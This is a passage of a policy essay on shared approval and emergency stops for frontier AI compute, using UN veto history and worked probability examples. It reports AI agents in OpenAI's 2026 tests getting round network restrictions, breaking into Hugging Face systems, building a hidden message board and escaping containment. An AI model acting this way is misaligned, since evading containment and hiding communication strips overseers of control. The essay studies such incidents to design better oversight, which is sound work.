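If some baseline of computation is always allowed, an approver who withholds consent to extract concessions has less to threaten. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares this baseline to a bill of rights. The baseline would cover chip clusters too small to be very dangerous, and specific work that authorities had signed as safe, such as running a particular model with its safeguards on. Many chips that serve existing models might run on the baseline all the time, and only developers would need a current licence.

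Nobody can reliably force owners to update a baseline, so a loophole in it may stay open permanently. The approvers might also sign a model as safe and discover its dangers only later, when they could no longer withdraw the approval. *Technical Options* adds that a generous baseline would leave the rules with little power, while a very strict one would be almost the same as a lock. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips and might have to come later.

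They also consider accepting the hostage problem and letting any approver halt the whole industry. The argument is that advanced AI could have global, even existential, consequences, so developing it should arguably require every major power's consent. They think this would be more feasible if the veto covered only the chips used for research, while chips that run finished systems, particularly critical ones, could fall back to a baseline. Approvers might also use their leverage for good, for example by forcing the others to share the benefits of AI more fairly or to take more care.

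Expiry stops the most risk-tolerant approver from keeping lax rules in force indefinitely, because the most cautious approver can refuse to renew them and insist on stricter ones. But the chips would lock whether an approver refused because it feared a disaster or because it wanted a trade concession. A general veto over research therefore appeals mainly to people who think stopping it for a bad reason would be much less harmful than continuing it without consent.

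### Day 91

Suppose three blocs must all sign any new rules, and the current rules expire after 90 days. Bloc A has 600,000 chips under the scheme and uses 200,000 of them for research. Bloc B has 300,000, with 100,000 in research. Bloc C has only 90,000, with 10,000 in research. A and B want a stricter limit on training runs, and C refuses to sign. The table gives the number of chips that stop on day 91 if the baseline allows all existing services but no research.

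| Default | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips lock | 600,000 | 300,000 | 90,000 |
| A and B extend the old rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips fall back to the baseline | 200,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Under lock-down, C idles ten of the other blocs' chips for every one of its own. If each chip earns $50 a day, A and B together lose $45 million a day and C loses $4.5 million. A and B would save money by meeting any demand from C that cost them less than $45 million a day. Customers of all three blocs also lose their services, and a hospital that relies on one of these models has no say in the decision.

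With a majority extension, everything keeps running under the old limit. C gets the result it wanted, and the people the stricter limit was supposed to protect remain at the same risk. If A and B had instead wanted a looser limit, the same extension would have kept the safer one in force. The extension also depends on B, because if B sides with C, the chips lock and A loses the most.

Under the baseline, existing services continue and research stops. The total damage is much smaller than under lock-down, but C now idles 30 of the other blocs' chips for every one of its own. A bloc that does little research loses little when it freezes everyone else's, and may be glad to hold back the leaders. That may be acceptable to a designer who wants research to proceed only with everyone's consent, but it is a serious flaw for one who is mainly worried about extortion.

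The scheme could combine the two milder defaults by letting two blocs extend the old rules once, for another 90 days, before the chips fall back to the baseline. Then C could not stop anything on day 91, and A and B could not run on outdated rules beyond day 180. An earlier deadline for signatures would also help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that parties to voluntary commitments promise to renew them some time before they expire, so that the others have warning if one intends to leave. If signatures were due on day 60, the three blocs would have 30 days to negotiate after C's refusal, with all their chips still running.

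## Giving someone the power to act in an emergency

A thirty-day negotiation is little help when a model has just broken out of its test environment, so someone has to be able to act before the full body votes. Emergency powers need separate rules for halting a system, restarting it, and using AI urgently for defence, for example to find and fix the software flaws that an attacker is exploiting.

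Few parties should have to agree to halt a model, because a needless halt usually wastes time and money, while a late one may allow irreversible harm. More parties should have to agree to restart it, because another day's wait is rarely a disaster, but a mistaken restart brings the danger back. Urgent defence is a harder case, because acting and waiting can both do lasting damage, and the party that acts may gain from it. For example, a government that runs an unapproved model to repel a cyberattack also gets practice in using it to launch one.

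Services that people already rely on are a partial exception. Halting a model that hospitals use can itself hurt patients, so a scheme might let one party halt research but require two to halt a live service.

### The arithmetic of stopping

Suppose five parties regularly review a training run. Each recognises a real emergency with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm over safe work with probability 0.05. If they judge independently, the threshold formula used earlier for releases gives the middle columns of this table.

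| Parties needed to stop | Real emergency stopped | Safe work halted | Average wait for that many to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 23% | 12 minutes |
| 2 | 99.3% | 2.3% | 27 minutes |
| 3 | 94% | 0.1% | 47 minutes |
| 4 | 74% | 0.003% | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| 5 | 33% | under 0.001% | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The last column assumes that all five recognise the emergency and that their response times are independent and exponentially distributed, with an average of one hour each. The average wait for the *k*th response, in hours, is then the sum of the first *k* terms of 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1.

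Requiring unanimity to stop the run misses two in three emergencies. Letting any one party stop it catches almost all of them, but with weekly reviews it also causes about 12 needless halts a year. Requiring two parties to agree reduces needless halts to about one a year, and requiring three reduces them to one every 17 years.

Requiring two of the five parties to agree is probably the right choice for a long halt. Letting one party order a halt catches another 0.64% of emergencies but stops another 20% of safe work. If one review in a hundred involves a real emergency, that change is worthwhile only if a missed emergency is at least about 3,150 times as bad as a needless halt. But a shorter needless halt does less harm. If missing an emergency is as bad as losing 10,000 days of work, one party should be able to order halts of up to about three days.

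These figures are too optimistic if all five parties rely on the same monitoring, just as a shared safety report weakens any approval threshold. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July.

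### Short stops and fresh consent

The usual compromise is to let one party stop the work for a fixed period, but require a larger group to extend the stop and new consent to restart. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI companies, with a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend and a right to a quick appeal.

An emergency stop with a time limit needs a rule for what happens when the time runs out. If every restart needs fresh consent, one party's stop lasts until the others agree to end it, and the time limit has no effect. If work always resumes when the time runs out, a dangerous system can restart because the approvers were slow. One solution is to let the stop lapse, and work resume under its earlier approval, unless the larger group confirms the stop. Confirmation cancels that approval, and the developer has to apply again.

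Suppose any one of five parties can stop a run for three days, and three of the five must then confirm the stop. If each party has a 0.8 chance of recognising a real emergency and learns nothing in those three days, they fail to confirm the stop in almost 6% of real emergencies, and dangerous work resumes. If an investigation raises each party's chance to 0.95, the failure rate falls to about 0.1%. The stop is therefore much more useful if the developer has to hand over its logs at once, and the three days should start only when it has done so.

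Twelve needless three-day halts a year would still stop work for about 35 days. One-day halts would reduce that to 12 days but leave less time to investigate.

A restart should depend on evidence that someone has fixed the cause. After OpenAI's agents used a shared internal service as a message board, the company rebuilt the service and wiped the board. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. But approvers can't learn much about a model that nobody is allowed to run, so the rule should allow contained tests before a full restart.

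The threshold for restarting could be the same as for the original approval. If restarting required unanimity, then once the larger group had confirmed a short stop, any party could make it permanent by refusing to restart, even if someone else had called the stop.

### Repeated stops as a disguised veto

A party that can stop a run for three days can order another stop as soon as the first lapses. About 122 stops would keep a competitor idle for a year, and two allies could take turns ordering them. The party would effectively have a veto, even if the scheme had deliberately denied it one.

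The scheme could require new evidence for a second stop. That would prevent the crudest abuse, but tests of a large model nearly always turn up something new to cite. The scheme could also limit each party to, say, four unconfirmed stops a year, which could delay a rival by at most 12 days. But a party might save its stops for the week before a major release, and the only party to notice a real emergency might have already used up its stops.

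It may be better to require a seconder for any further stops after a party's first unconfirmed one. With the probabilities above, at least one of the other four parties would recognise a real emergency 99.8% of the time, so this would reduce safety only slightly. A party objecting to safe work would find an honest seconder only 19% of the time. Allies could still second each other, which is a reason to require a seconder from outside the party's bloc.

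Fines for unconfirmed stops would discourage honest alarms as well as dishonest ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. But unlike a Toyota worker, who gains nothing from stopping the line, a rival government might gain a good deal from stopping a training run. A scheme could protect the individual inspectors who raise an alarm while limiting how often their government may act on an alarm.

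### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has halted parts of its own work several times since the Hugging Face incident, which gives some evidence of how stops work in practice. Immediately after the incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models. The company kept its largest planned run on hold. It decided job by job what could safely resume and gave priority to safety and alignment research.

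The same document contains a good rule for uncertain alarms, under which nobody has to prove that the danger is real before stopping the activity. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline during a training exercise exploited a gap in the network controls to question an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to end the run by hand. If the alert counted as critical, the teams exceeded the 30-minute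 limit by about two hours.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The public learned of the pause around 25 September. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI also expected to have to pause again.

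OpenAI has since described a central halt system. *Control Room* explains that it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself goes down. The system acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even when a researcher's own program has no stop function, as 日本時事新聞 notes. OpenAI followed this on 18 November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, a wider account of its safeguards.

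The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the work. A reliable switch would have helped in September, when the automatic one failed, but someone must still have the authority to use it and be willing to.

OpenAI keeps that authority inside the company. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which it said in August it would revise, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for deployment. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

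OpenAI also set the conditions for its own restart in September. The conditions were sensible. The company would validate its fixes, attack the new defences in further tests, and train a new model to replace the one that had escaped. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An outside approver would need much the same documents to judge a restart.

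### Testing whether a stop is real

Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, as far as they could see, no leading laboratory had described who outside the company could stop anything. They expect a laboratory that claims to have a stop authority to publish four things:

- the name of the person who holds the power
- the date from which it applies
- a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
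- a stop that someone has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or an admission that neither has happened

OpenAI has used its power to stop expensive work, but it does much less well on independence. Rosenbacke and colleagues would test independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They propose supervisors who work inside each laboratory but are paid from a pooled fund, and whom the laboratory cannot fire. These supervisors could block the start of a very large training run, the release of a very capable model, or the use of autonomous agents outside a contained environment.

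A contract between the laboratories and an independent body would create these powers, but a laboratory facing an expensive stop might withdraw or move its work abroad. The paper therefore treats the contract as a step towards legislation. In August, US lawmakers were working to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

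A supervisor may also hold a power and never use it. The Swiss financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and took many lesser measures, but had not used its strongest power when the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so others can review them. They acknowledge that their historical examples do not prove the proposal would work. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject.

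Before a rocket launch, each station is polled in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. This works well because a rocket on the pad is fairly safe and everyone in the room wants it to fly eventually. The same kind of poll would suit a team about to start its own AI training run. Among rival states, a "no-go" would be a veto, which any state could use to hold out for concessions. The poll ends at liftoff, and after that someone needs the power to act alone.

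Stock exchanges offer a better model for stopping something already under way. They halt trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index halts trading for 15 minutes during most of the day, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The shorter halt expires automatically, as an emergency stop does if nobody confirms it.

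No single number measures danger from AI as well as a share index measures prices. Still, some triggers are clear enough, such as an internet connection from a training run that should have none. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a fixed trigger still requires judgement, because someone has to define it and check whether the work has crossed it. The parties can at least debate most of this before an emergency.

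### Switches for all nine founders

Forethought's proposed joint AGI project would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The switches are mainly meant to deter one partner, the United States, from taking full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI.

Under the proposal, all the founders' leaders "have access to" the switches, but it is unclear whether each can act alone. A switch that needed American consent would be useless against an American takeover, so individual founders or a group of them must be able to use it without that consent. If each of the nine founders independently raised a false alarm 5% of the time, letting any one of them stop the project would halt safe work 37% of the time. Requiring two would reduce that to 7%.

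A three-day limit on a stop makes sense for a safety alarm but not here, because the government that had seized the data centres would soon be able to use them again. One possible remedy builds on Forethought's plan for the model weights. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. If a stop also erased the working copies, one or two founders could shut the project down, but six would have to agree to restart it. The switches would still have to take effect before American forces could disconnect the ones on American soil.

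### Article 51 and the right to act first

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state that suffers an armed attack to defend itself, and its allies to help, without waiting for a Security Council vote. They must report their actions to the Council immediately. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain international peace and security.

Few people would want a country under attack to wait for nine votes and no veto. But the permission to act in self-defence lasts until the Council acts, and a permanent member can block that action, leaving the claim of self-defence unresolved whatever its merits. The United States justified its 1989 invasion of Panama partly as self-defence, then vetoed a draft resolution condemning it. Russia reported its invasion of Ukraine to the Council under Article 51 on 24 February 2022, and the next day vetoed a draft resolution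 calling for its withdrawal.

Reporting does have some value. In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim that support for rebels in Nicaragua was collective self-defence, and counted the failure to report to the Security Council as evidence against it. But the United States then vetoed draft resolutions calling on it to comply with the judgment, and Russia's prompt report in 2022 shows how easy it is to file one.

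Governments have also stretched the idea of an armed attack. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and called this self-defence, on the grounds that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike but imposed no sanctions. A stricter test dates from the 1840s, when the American secretary of state Daniel Webster argued that the need for self-defence must leave "no moment for deliberation". If states may act years before a danger arrives, they can use the emergency exception to avoid seeking approval, even though they usually have time to ask for it.

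This strain would be worse under an AI agreement. Other governments can usually see an armed attack, but a claim that a rival is close to building superintelligence may depend on secret intelligence about a data centre. If the United States or China acted on such a claim under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, it could then block any finding against itself in the council's review, much as permanent members do in the UN Security Council.

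Time limits could partly correct this when AI is used for defence. Suppose a state under cyberattack may run an unapproved model for seven days if it reports the use immediately, and must then stop unless the approvers extend the permission. A deadlock would end the emergency use. But an attacker or its ally with a veto could cut off a genuine defence, so a majority should decide on the extension, with both the defender and the alleged attacker abstaining.

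Approvers could also settle much of this before any attack. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives advanced cyber capabilities only to vetted defenders, according to 日本時事新聞. An agreement could similarly let named teams in each country use a powerful model to find and repair flaws in their own systems without a vote. Breaking into an attacker's computers would still need separate consent, because blaming the wrong party could start a new conflict.

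## Providing a lawful way round a veto

The approvers may still be deadlocked when an emergency power expires after a few days. The parties that wanted to act must then give up or act without permission, unless the scheme offers them another lawful step. The UN's members have tried several. They can take the matter to the General Assembly, make a permanent member answer for its veto there, require a party to a dispute to abstain, or promise in advance not to use the veto in the worst cases.

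### Taking the matter to the General Assembly

By September 1950 the Soviet Union had ended its boycott of the Security Council and was vetoing drafts on Korea. The United States and its allies turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and they could count on a large majority. The Assembly adopted resolution 377, *Uniting for peace* (1950). It applies when there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and the Council fails to act "because of lack of unanimity of the permanent members". The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, including armed force if someone has already broken the peace. If the Assembly isn't in session, it can meet within 24 hours.

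Nine members of the Council can refer a matter to the Assembly (seven were enough before the Council grew), and a majority of the UN's members can call a session too. The referral is a procedural decision, so no permanent member can veto it, as United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) explains. Most scholars think a threatened veto is enough to open this route, but some think a veto must be cast. The Assembly then needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting to make a recommendation, not counting abstentions.

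The sponsors avoid the veto but get a much weaker decision. Resolution 377 gave the Assembly no powers beyond those in the Charter, so the Assembly can only make recommendations, while the Council's decisions are binding.

The route changed little on the battlefield in Korea. After another Soviet veto in November 1950, the Council removed the subject from its agenda, also a procedural step, so that the Assembly could discuss it freely. In February 1951 the Assembly called on states to assist the UN's forces there. Security Council Report counts this as the only time the Assembly has recommended force under resolution 377. But those forces had been fighting since the previous summer under the Council's resolutions, and scholars still disagree about whether the Assembly added anything.

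Suez was a much bigger success. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October 1956. The next day Britain and France vetoed two draft resolutions in the Security Council, and on 31 October they began bombing Egypt. That day the UN Security Council's *Resolution 119* (1956) called an emergency session of the General Assembly, passing with exactly the seven votes it needed and two against. The Assembly called for the foreign forces to withdraw and created the first UN peacekeeping force, and the British and French troops left before the end of the year. The United States' refusal to help Britain defend the pound probably did more to change minds in London than the Assembly's vote, but the peacekeepers made it easier to leave.

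Within days the Council used the same procedure over Hungary, where Soviet troops were crushing an uprising. The Assembly condemned the intervention and demanded that the troops withdraw, but they stayed. No government had comparable leverage over Moscow that it was willing to use.

After 1982, the Council did not refer another matter to the Assembly until February 2022, when Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly deplored the aggression and demanded a complete withdrawal, but Russia ignored the demand. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended an international register of the damage, and six months later the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, set one up in The Hague. The register preserves claims that Ukraine may one day be able to enforce, though it doesn't stop the war.

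Both sides have used resolution 377 against each other. The Soviet Union requested the 1967 session on the Middle East, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace* (2013). The route is also less necessary now that the Assembly meets all year round, rather than for about three months, and can take up a deadlocked subject in an ordinary session. It did so in 2016, when it created a body to collect evidence of serious crimes in Syria.

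An AI agreement could let a deadlocked council refer a question to a conference of all its member states. If the conference could only make recommendations, a chip that needs five signatures would still not run the job. Someone must have the power to act on the recommendation without the objector's help, as the peacekeepers did in Egypt and the Council of Europe did with the register. The agreement could therefore list the actions the conference may take by a two-thirds vote, such as publishing test results, sending inspectors or extending an emergency stop. The conference should not be able to permit the release of a model's weights, because nobody can reverse a release. A conference that can meet within 24 hours would have time to debate a three-day stop before it lapsed.

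### Making an objector answer for its veto

On 26 April 2022 the Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, proposed by Liechtenstein, without a vote. The resolution requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of a veto by a permanent member, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. It also invites the Council to send a special report at least 72 hours before the debate. The member that cast the veto may speak first. It doesn't have to explain itself, but by early 2026 every vetoing member had chosen to speak.

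In 2012 five small states had made a stricter proposal, to ask any permanent member that used its veto to circulate a written explanation consistent with the Charter. They withdrew it after the permanent members opposed it and the UN's chief lawyer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority. The politics had changed by 2022, when Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and the United States, Britain and France were among the 83 sponsors of the new rule. These three gave up little by supporting it, because Britain and France had long since stopped using their vetoes and many American vetoes concern Israel, which the Assembly already discusses often.

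The Assembly had held 13 of these debates by the end of 2025. In another, on 16 April 2026, Russia and China defended their vetoes over the Strait of Hormuz. Russia complained that the sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII of the Charter without solving the problem, and China said its veto had helped to bring about a temporary ceasefire, according to UNifeed's *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO* (2026). Other governments could hear and answer these reasons, but in UNifeed's account neither country named a text it would have accepted.

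It is much less clear whether the debates change behaviour. In July 2022 a Russian veto on aid to Syria led to a compromise four days later, and Denmark credited the "collective voice of conscience" of the elected members. The Assembly didn't debate that veto until 21 July, more than a week after the compromise. In March 2024 the Council also adopted a resolution on Gaza three days after a Russian and Chinese veto, two weeks before the debate. Members may have compromised partly because they expected a debate, but nobody has shown this.

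Russia argues that the rule has failed by its own standard. *Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a UNGA Meeting* counts 17 vetoes since April 2022, against six in what it calls an analogous period of two and a half years before that. But the statement dates from late 2025, so the later period was more than three and a half years long. The figures cover draft resolutions and leave out amendments, including two on Ukraine that Russia vetoed in February 2025.

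| Period | Length | Draft resolutions vetoed | Per year | Per year, leaving out Gaza and Palestinian membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 to April 2022 | 2.4 years | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| April 2022 to November 2025 | 3.6 years | 17 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

The veto rate nearly doubled rather than nearly tripled. Nine of the 17 later vetoes concerned the war in Gaza or Palestinian membership of the UN, and without them the rate fell slightly. That doesn't show that the rule worked, since leaving out the worst subject can improve any record. But a before-and-after comparison can prove little when one conflict accounts for about half the cases. The figures also can't show whether members have switched to threatening vetoes, which doesn't lead to a debate.

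The debates cost about $1 million in all, by Evstigneeva's figures. Preventing even one bad veto would justify that, but otherwise the money was wasted. An AI body could get more from a similar rule by asking for reasons earlier. A refusal would count only once the approver had filed a written explanation and named the test or safeguard that would change its mind. The developer could then alter the release while the approvers were still considering it. Some reasons would have to stay confidential, since a public account of how a model helps to make a pathogen would be dangerous. Independent experts could read the full explanation and publish a summary.

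### Keeping an interested party out of the vote

Explaining a veto doesn't stop a permanent member from judging its own case. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter contains a remedy, the Yalta rule that a party to a dispute must abstain. In the early years India abstained under the rule four times, Britain three times and Egypt once, which made Britain the only permanent member to obey it. Argentina cited the rule in 1960, when it sat out a vote on Israel's seizure of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Hardly any country has obeyed the rule since then.

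When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea in March 2014, no Council member objected to its voting. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have feared that their own votes would be challenged in the same way. Norway, Ecuador and others have complained since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in 2024 the UN's members called for full adherence to the rule. Nine speakers from outside the Council repeated that call at a Council debate in November 2025, but no Council member did.

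Even a willing Council would have trouble applying the rule. The rule doesn't cover enforcement decisions, and Council members often leave a draft's legal basis vague to win agreement, which makes it hard to tell whether the draft is one. Members can also call a conflict a "situation" instead of a "dispute", and the Charter doesn't define a party to a dispute. The International Court of Justice could clarify these points if the Assembly asked for its opinion. Alternatively, sponsors could state in each draft that it falls under the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement.

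In an AI scheme, the equivalent is to exclude a developer and its home state from votes on the developer's own models. The effect depends on what the approvers are voting on. Suppose a release needs the consent of four of five approvers, and the developer's home state always says yes. If the home state is excluded and the requirement falls to three of the remaining four, nothing changes, because three of them already had to agree. If the requirement stays at four, all of them must agree. Using the earlier probabilities for release decisions, the share of safe releases approved then falls from 95% to 66%, and the share of unsafe releases approved falls from 2.7% to 0.2%.

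Recusal helps much more with emergency stops. Suppose three of the five must confirm a stop, each of the other four has a 0.8 chance of recognising a real emergency, and the home state always votes against. A stop in a real emergency is then confirmed 82% of the time. If the home state steps aside and two of the other four are enough, this rises to 97%. However, they would also confirm 1.4% of needless stops instead of 0.05%. If the home state has a veto and no duty to abstain, the stop is never confirmed.

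A designer should define an interested party in advance, for example as the state where the developer is based, any state that hosts the chips and any that owns a large share of the company. Rivals have interests too, but excluding every state with a competing laboratory could leave the decision to countries that know little about frontier models. Recusal also needs a reasonably large panel. On a council of only the United States and China, if one recused itself, the other would decide alone.

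### Promising not to veto

In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. That year a group of small and medium-sized states also launched a code of conduct for all UN members, since any of them may serve on the Council. States that accept it promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain made the word "credible" a condition of its support, perhaps to guard against drafts with another political purpose.

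By March 2026, 107 states supported the French and Mexican proposal and 130 had accepted the code. France supports both, and Britain supports only the code. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast every veto since 1990, have signed neither. The permanent members that made a pledge were therefore the ones with the least use for a veto. The pledges may still affect how elected members vote, and critics can cite them as a standard, but they have not yet restrained a government that wanted to use its veto.

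A pledge also leaves open who decides when it applies. France has considered giving that decision to the UN Secretary-General, possibly at the request of fifty states from different regions. Earlier, in 2001, the commission that introduced the responsibility to protect suggested exempting cases in which a permanent member's vital interests were at stake. That exemption might have made the pledge easier to sign, but a government that wants to use its veto can nearly always claim a vital interest.

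For AI, approvers could agree in advance on the grounds for refusing a release. These might include a failed test for help with biological weapons, inadequate protection of the weights, or a developer's refusal to show its data. An approver who refused would have to cite one of these grounds, and a technical panel would check whether the evidence supported it. If it did not, the refusal would count as an abstention.

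The list will miss some dangers, because developers will discover abilities that nobody thought to test for. An approver could therefore refuse on a ground not on the list, but the refusal would expire after thirty days unless another approver agreed. The parties could also promise never to veto a stop when a model has escaped its test environment. That promise would be easier to enforce than a pledge about atrocities if the agreement specified which monitoring alerts counted as an escape.

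### Whether the great powers would stay

A state that joined because it had a veto has less reason to stay once others can get round it. If two thirds of a conference could order the United States or China to shut down its best models, the outvoted country might leave and keep training. The UN's planners accepted the veto largely to keep major powers from leaving when outvoted.

Resolution 377 has existed for 76 years, and no permanent member has left the UN because of it. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States have all seen the Assembly take up matters over their objections. This shows that permanent members can tolerate some ways round a veto, but it is weak evidence that they would tolerate a binding override. They may have put up with the Assembly because they could ignore it. Russia resents even the veto debates, which aren't binding, and Evstigneeva wants a clear division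 of labour so that the Assembly doesn't encroach on the Council.

An override therefore has to be narrow enough that members would rather put up with it than leave. Losing a vote on an inspection, a deadline or the choice of a chair is irritating, but few governments would give up access to shared chips or markets over it. But a great power would probably insist on a veto over an order to dismantle a national programme. The scheme could also let an objector delay a decision for a fixed time, much as Intelsat's rules once allowed the Europeans to hold up an American proposal for 60 days.

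An override that imposes a restriction is more likely to break up the agreement than one that permits something, because a state that loses a vote on restricting its own training can leave and train anyway. But overrides that permit something irreversible are worse for safety, even if they cause fewer departures, because a state that opposes releasing weights but is outvoted can't undo the release by leaving.

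### Whether the UN could be the wider body

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026, France chaired the first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council, as did Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

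They mostly asked for measures well short of shared approval. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Both also asked for a system for reporting serious incidents. Bengio went further and called for licences for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

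The United States opposed international control. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that he also warned against "digital hegemony".

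An American veto would presumably stop the UN Security Council from imposing controls. In principle, nine Council members could then refer an AI emergency to the General Assembly under resolution 377. They would first have to treat the emergency as a threat to the peace, and France has argued that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get. But the Assembly could only recommend a halt, and the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, could ignore the recommendation.

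A recent vote suggests that a two-thirds majority would also be hard to reach. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions, but abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds majority. The 79 votes in favour were 58% of those cast for or against, enough for an ordinary resolution but 12 short of two thirds.

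However, the vote is a poor measure of support for shared approval. The draft left out military uses and dealt mainly with AI in development and the UN's role in discussing it. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, and some governments may have voted against it because of who sponsored it. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. The European Union said it prejudged a separate UN process, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly on procedural grounds. A draft from another sponsor about a real emergency might do much better.

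For votes on particular models, a conference of the states that have joined the AI agreement would be better than the Assembly. Its members would have accepted the rules and given up something to join, and the agreement could make their votes binding on a short list of subjects. The UN could still collect incident reports and hear an approver's reasons for refusing. Incident reporting is the most promising place to start, since the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in the same week that they disagreed at the Council.

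## When states act without approval: Kosovo and after

A recommendation to stop does little to protect people in immediate danger, and a government that could protect them may decide to act without permission. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over the treatment of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. It did not ask the Security Council to authorise the war, because it expected Russia and China to refuse. Anyone who drafts an AI agreement should expect that a member will one day act without approval and say afterwards that it had no choice.

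### Three resolutions, none permitting force

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which with Montenegro made up what was left of Yugoslavia. Most people there were ethnic Albanians, and the government in Belgrade had taken away their self-rule by 1990. By 1998 a guerrilla group, the Kosovo Liberation Army, was attacking the Serbian police, who responded with violent repression. *The Kosovo Crisis*, by Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, reports that by the end of May 1998 300 people were dead and 12,000 were refugees in neighbouring Albania. The UN Security Council adopted three binding resolutions that year, all under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

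| Resolution | Date | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| 1160 | 31 March 1998 | Banned arms sales to Yugoslavia and called for self-administration in Kosovo |
| 1199 | 23 September 1998 | Found a threat to peace, demanded a ceasefire and told Yugoslavia to withdraw units used against civilians |
| 1203 | 24 October 1998 | Endorsed agreements that let international monitors into Kosovo |

None of these resolutions contained the phrase "all necessary means", which would have authorised force. Russia said in September that the Council was not authorising force. In October Russia and China both abstained, and China said that nobody should read the text as permission to use or threaten force. No member contradicted them. The Council could therefore agree on an embargo, a ceasefire and monitors, and was deadlocked only over force.

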